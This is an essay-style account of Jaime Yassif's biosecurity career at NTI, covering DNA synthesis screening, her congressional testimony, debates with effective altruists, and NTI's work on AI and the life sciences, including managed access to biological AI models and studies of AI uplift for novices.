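IBBIS is the most concrete result of Yassif's time at NTI, since it is an independent organisation and maintains a tool that companies can use. The funders' pledge also went ahead, as the Bio Funders Compact. So far, IBBIS is still best known for DNA screening, the narrow task it began with. Yassif warned in 2021 that weak leadership or a loss of focus could make it less effective, and that it would need support from many countries.

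### Requests to Congress

Yassif took these plans to Congress twice. On 8 December 2021 she testified before a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee alongside Andrew Weber, her former superior at the Defense Department, and two other experts. In *Testimony of Jaime M. Yassif at U.S. House Hearing* (2021), she asked members to support IBBIS and the Joint Assessment Mechanism. She also asked for an international fund to help countries prepare for pandemics, starting with at least $2 billion from the United States and receiving at least $10 billion a year from all sources.

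The World Bank launched a smaller version of the fund, called the Pandemic Fund, in November 2022. It had about $1.4 billion in pledges, including $450 million from the United States, and Congress authorised American participation that December. Yassif was one of many people who had called for such a fund, and the Biden administration already supported the idea when she testified.

Her second appearance was before the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic on 18 October 2023. According to *Testimony of Jaime M. Yassif at U.S. House Hearing* (2023), she made five requests:

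- spend 2 to 4 per cent of the money for pandemic research and development on better biosafety and biosecurity
- create a government office to develop new safeguards
- make DNA synthesis screening a legal requirement within two years
- carry out the biosecurity plans that the government had already published
- give IBBIS political and diplomatic support

The screening law she requested would cover makers of benchtop machines as well as companies that sell DNA. To make screening affordable, she suggested tax incentives or grants, and a rule that institutions receiving federal money buy only from suppliers that screen. She said companies in the industry had told NTI they would welcome some regulation. The Washington Examiner's *Biosafety reforms emerge as bipartisan opening in House in wake of pandemic* (2023) reported that Republicans and Democrats seemed to find common ground at the hearing.

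The government adopted part of the idea without a new law. Less than two weeks after the hearing, President Joe Biden ordered officials to write screening rules for federally funded buyers, and the White House published them in April 2024. In May 2025, President Donald Trump told officials to revise or replace the rules within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. Yassif's two-year deadline passed in October 2025 without a law requiring companies to screen. NTI has since endorsed another bill, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026, according to Longterm Wiki.

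This history supports Yassif's case for legislation, because a new president could unsettle the rules with a single order. It also shows that a well-received hearing can achieve little by itself.

### Disagreements with effective altruists

Much of the private money for Yassif's field came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. She told 80,000 Hours that she was grateful for this support and admired the movement's rigour, but she disagreed with some of its members on three points.

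Yassif thought effective altruists were too eager to find one intervention hundreds of times better than the rest. In her experience, people could find flaws in every biosecurity proposal and were then tempted to drop it. She preferred a "layered defence" of many imperfect measures, starting with those that closed the biggest gaps. She also rejected the view that states are so much more dangerous than terrorists that the field can neglect terrorists. She thought some effective altruists favoured technology because it let them avoid the slow work of building coalitions and changing institutions.

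The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that five or ten measures might each cut the risk by 30 to 50 per cent. Five such measures would together leave about 3 to 17 per cent of the original risk. This assumes that each measure removes the same share of whatever risk the others leave, but in practice several may fail together. For example, a state with its own laboratories and DNA synthesisers could avoid commercial suppliers, outside funders and journals at once. This is a reason to combine different kinds of measures, as Yassif does by treating intent and capabilities separately, but it also means a long list of safeguards may offer less protection than it seems to.

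A stronger challenge comes from people who would put detection and physical defences first. Prevention has to work in every country and against every kind of attacker, and much of Yassif's programme depends on governments that have failed to agree for decades. A good mask works without a treaty, regardless of the virus's origin. If a reusable mask cost $10 and lasted 20 years in storage, protecting one person would cost 50 cents a year, and a stockpile for all 340 million Americans would cost about $3.4 billion. Weber has proposed widespread genetic sequencing to spot new pathogens early, followed by rapid production of mRNA vaccines for the whole world.

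Yassif agreed with Weber's proposals and said governments should invest heavily in them. But she argued that the world should not depend on stopping an outbreak after it has begun, because any system can fail. She said others were already doing good work on detection and response, and that she could contribute more by focusing on prevention, which fewer people were working on.

This is a convincing reason for Yassif to specialise in prevention. It is less help to a funder deciding what to fund next, because a problem may be neglected because it is hard to solve. Her rule of closing the biggest gaps first could favour either side. DNA screening is a good candidate for funding, since the tools exist and most of the market already uses them. The case for funding the Joint Assessment Mechanism before masks or early detection is weaker, because its value depends on cooperation from the governments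 that may have something to hide.

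## How AI entered her work

AI appeared late in Yassif's public work. She did not mention it in her interview with 80,000 Hours in late 2021, although she spoke at length about new technology advancing faster than its safeguards. Her earliest known mention of it is in her testimony to Congress that December. Yassif told the subcommittee that automation and "continued advances in AI-based approaches" were making it faster to design, build and test engineered organisms. She also thought AI might help investigators trace the origin of an outbreak, but she made no request of the subcommittee on either point.

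Her main argument at the time was that the technical barriers to engineering biology were falling, so more people could make a dangerous pathogen, by design or by accident. She repeated it in an article for *The Economist*, *Jaime Yassif on the need for better safeguarding of bioscience*. The article probably dates from late 2022, because it refers to a controversy that autumn over an engineered covid virus at Boston University as recent. Most of her examples did not involve AI. DNA was getting cheaper, laboratories could buy machines to print their own, and journals were publishing research on making pathogens spread more easily. She mentioned AI in only half a sentence, as one of the things that would advance bioengineering in the coming years.

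Yassif's work turned to AI in October 2023, eleven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when NTI published a long report on AI and the life sciences that she co-wrote. In her testimony to politicians that month, she listed AI among the emerging biological risks, along with DNA synthesis and benchtop machines, but none of her five recommendations was about AI.

AI gave Yassif a new reason to make much the same argument as before, that developers should build in safeguards before a technology spreads. But software is harder to control than DNA, because a company can refuse to ship a DNA order, while a developer cannot take back a model after putting it online for anyone to download.

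### The 2023 report

*The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences* (2023) drew on interviews with more than 30 experts in AI, biology and policy, and on an online workshop in August 2023. Its five authors were Sarah Carter, a science policy consultant; Nicole Wheeler of the University of Birmingham; and Sabrina Chwalek, Christopher Isaac and Yassif of NTI. They did not say who wrote which part. They did not seek consensus among the experts, and the recommendations are the authors' own. The report was launched in London alongside the British government's AI Safety Summit, according to NTI's *Urgent Steps Needed to Safeguard Rapidly Advancing AI-Bioscience Technologies*.

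Carter and colleagues distinguished chatbots from biological AI models, which they called biodesign tools. Chatbots such as ChatGPT learn mainly from human language, and anyone can use them. They might enable more people to do harm by gathering scattered information and explaining it in plain words. Biological AI models learn from data such as protein and DNA sequences, and mostly help specialists design new molecules. Fewer people can use them, but they might increase the maximum harm a biological agent could do, because their designs need not resemble anything in nature.

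The experts disagreed most about chatbots. Nearly all of them thought a malicious person could use one to learn about dangerous agents, but some said it would add little to an ordinary internet search. Chatbots also made things up, and a beginner would struggle to notice. The experts also disagreed about how far a chatbot could teach the practical skills scientists learn by working in a lab, and how many of those skills an attacker would need. Someone trained in a related field might gain more than a novice, because they would already have laboratory experience and could spot more errors.

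The doubts about biological AI models concerned what they could design. The most advanced ones worked on single proteins, and researchers considered a protein design tool successful if 20 to 50 per cent of its designs did what they wanted. A pathogen is far more complicated than a single protein. Scientists had the genome of the COVID-19 virus early in the pandemic, but could not work out from it how easily the virus would spread or how ill it would make people. Those outcomes depend on many genes acting together, on the people infected and on how societies respond. Some of the experts therefore worried less about wholly new agents than about small changes to existing ones.

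The line between the two kinds of AI was already blurring in 2023, when some interviewees expected chatbots to start operating specialist tools for their users. In early 2026, Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, predicted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that people would ask AI agents biological questions, and that the agents would run specialist tools and explain the results in ordinary language. If he is right, the need for expertise will be less of a safeguard than it was when NTI carried out its interviews.

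Carter and colleagues made six recommendations:

- set up an international forum where AI developers and biosecurity experts can agree on safeguards
- find faster ways for governments to make and revise rules
- put existing safeguards into wide use, including tests of models before release
- study safeguards whose value is uncertain, such as limits on data or computing power
- strengthen checks at the point where a digital design becomes physical, above all DNA synthesis screening
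- use AI to improve pandemic preparedness

The fifth recommendation follows most directly from Yassif's earlier work. Someone still has to make a dangerous design, which gives screeners a chance to catch it. But AI makes screening harder because a newly designed protein may do the same thing as a known toxin without looking much like it. The paper called for screening software that predicts what a sequence does as well as checking what it resembles.

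But many of the experts doubted that controlling computing power, a popular idea in AI policy, would do much for biosecurity. Training the largest chatbots takes huge numbers of chips, which a government could in principle monitor, but many biological AI models need only modest equipment.

The sixth recommendation reflects how much the authors thought AI could help defenders. One expert estimated that AI could help scientists design new antibodies within days of obtaining a pathogen's genome and produce them within weeks, while older methods take months to produce them. AI might also help trace an engineered organism to the laboratory that made it, which would support the deterrence strategy Yassif had described in 2021. These were forecasts, and developers would still need to test a drug, manufacture it and get it to patients.

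### How much AI helps in the laboratory

In 2023, the argument over practical skill rested largely on opinion. Two studies have since provided data. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices, in which one group could use AI chatbots and the other had only the internet. Over eight weeks, both groups attempted harmless laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus.

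In the AI group, 5.2 per cent of people completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet group. Only about nine people completed it in all, far too few to show a difference either way. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the results, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an uncertainty range from about a quarter less likely to more than two and a half times as likely.

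Zhang and colleagues (2026) got a much clearer result in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, which tested work done entirely on a computer. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it. The novices with AI also beat experts working without AI on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

Together the studies suggest that AI was closing novices' gap in knowledge faster than their gap in laboratory skill. This partly supports the sceptics NTI interviewed. But the laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and companies have since released more capable ones. Neither study measured how much AI helps trained biologists, who already have the skill the novices lacked. A safety policy that depends on laboratory work staying difficult would rest on the least certain part of this evidence.

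### Managed access

NTI's main proposal for biological AI models is managed access, which means giving vetted users a risky tool or dataset under conditions instead of releasing it to everyone or withholding it entirely. The 2023 report already contained the main parts of the idea.

A developer would first test the tool for possible misuse, with help from biosecurity experts, and then set restrictions in proportion to the risk. Most tools might need none. Testing is difficult to do well. Testers can see whether a model will propose something dangerous, but making the thing to find out whether it works could be irresponsible or illegal. Even a list of test questions might guide someone with bad intentions.

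In the report, Carter and colleagues suggested giving access to people who belong to a recognised institution and have a reasonable purpose. Academic groups develop most of these tools and have no staff to check applicants, so the report also raised the possibility of a central body that would verify people once on behalf of many developers.

The terms of use depend on keeping the model on the developer's computers. Users send requests and receive answers but never get a copy of it. The developer can then refuse a request, keep records, correct a fault or withdraw access. It can also start with a small group of testers and widen access as it learns more.

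These limits hinder science because researchers expect to inspect, alter and build on each other's models, and peer reviewers often need to run them. Running a controlled service takes money and staff that many university groups lack. The report acknowledged that vetting by institution could also shut out scientists in poorer countries. Several of the academics NTI interviewed thought their colleagues might accept limits, but only after a long effort to persuade them, their funders and their journals.

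The many tools already public pose a harder problem. Transformer reported in early 2026 that most biological AI models were open-source and lacked safeguards. In a 2025 survey of 375 models, the research group Epoch AI had found safeguards in only 3 per cent. Restricting a new tool achieves little if a free one does the same job, and anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. Managed access therefore makes most sense for the few future models with dangerous capabilities that no public model has. For ordinary protein design, it would burden honest scientists while barely slowing anyone else.

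The same reasoning favours controlling data, at least data that nobody has published yet. In 2023 only a few of NTI's experts supported this, and many were sceptical because so much data was already online. But they pointed out that information on what makes pathogens dangerous was scarce, and that automated experiments for public health might soon produce much more of it. Whoever runs those experiments can decide, before any copies exist, who sees the results. By 2026, NTI was reporting that a growing number of leading scientists wanted safeguards on high-risk biological data.

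Managed access already has a small working example. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, studied whether DNA screening software could recognise proteins that AI had redesigned. The software missed some of them, and an update caught most but not all. The researchers gave their sensitive data and methods to IBBIS, the organisation that NTI had set up under Yassif, which reviews requests and gives different users different levels of access. Wheeler, who had worked with Yassif on the 2023 report, co-wrote the paper. The arrangement shows that managed access can work for one dataset whose owners want it, but a popular model with thousands of users is a much harder case.

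### The forum and its results

NTI acted on its first recommendation by setting up the AIxBio Global Forum in 2024. AIxBio is NTI's shorthand for the overlap between AI and the life sciences. Under the 2023 plan, the forum's members would be AI developers from companies and universities, and biosecurity experts from governments and non-profits, who would share good practice, watch for new risks and try to establish international norms. Like IBBIS, the forum relies on persuasion, so a developer who ignores it faces no penalty.

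Other parts of the agenda have progressed unevenly, with the large AI companies going furthest. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent that July. Both companies run these models on their own computers, so they can monitor use in the way NTI recommended. But several companies were already testing and restricting their chatbots when NTI did its interviews, and many other groups were asking for the same things, so little of this can be credited to Yassif.

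Developers of biological AI models have done less. One exception is the Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, which left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data for its genome model Evo 2. Britain and the United States have set up bodies that test advanced models for biological and other dangers. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 left that testing with the American body and backed DNA screening for institutions with federal funding. Few governments, if any, appear to have adopted the "radically new, more agile approach" to regulation that the 2023 report called for.

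NTI's tone had meanwhile become more urgent. In 2023, Yassif and her co-authors stressed how uncertain the experts were about when AI might make serious misuse possible. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*, NTI's 2025 report with recommendations for governments, industry and philanthropists, called harmful use of these capabilities "a plausible near-term risk". NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* for winter 2025–2026 said the next 18 months would probably be pivotal in determining whether companies' voluntary safety practices, new testing methods and international coordination could keep up with the technology. NTI lists both publications on Yassif's profile page but presents them as the work of its biological team, so they are weaker evidence of her own views than her testimony or her article.

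The scan came out in March 2026, so the 18 months end around September 2027. NTI's summary does not define "keeping up", so the forecast will be hard to score. The next edition, for spring 2026, was less alarming. It described "steady, incremental progress" in biological AI tools and heavy investment by AI companies in the life sciences. It also reported that AI coding agents were making computational biology easier to enter. This matches Yassif's earlier argument about falling barriers, but with AI as the main cause.

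### Leaving NTI

By then Yassif was no longer running the programme. She stepped down at the end of 2025 and then advised the biological team as a consultant. Her World Economic Forum profile lists her as a senior advisor at NTI, although the biography on the same page still lists her as vice president. NTI has not publicly explained her change of role.

Her successor is Jake Jordan, the chemical engineer who earlier led NTI's biosecurity innovation initiative. According to NTI, he then advised two US government agencies that fund ambitious research, one for defence and one for health, and supported Operation Warp Speed, the emergency COVID-19 vaccine programme. Most recently, he led work on a $400 million portfolio of scientific and engineering contracts. When NTI's chief executive, Christine Wormuth, announced his appointment, she pointed to the rapid advances where AI meets the life sciences.

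Yassif's listed affiliation, Technology Governance Solutions, LLC, suggests that she still works on governing new technology, but NTI's page does not describe the company's work or her role there.
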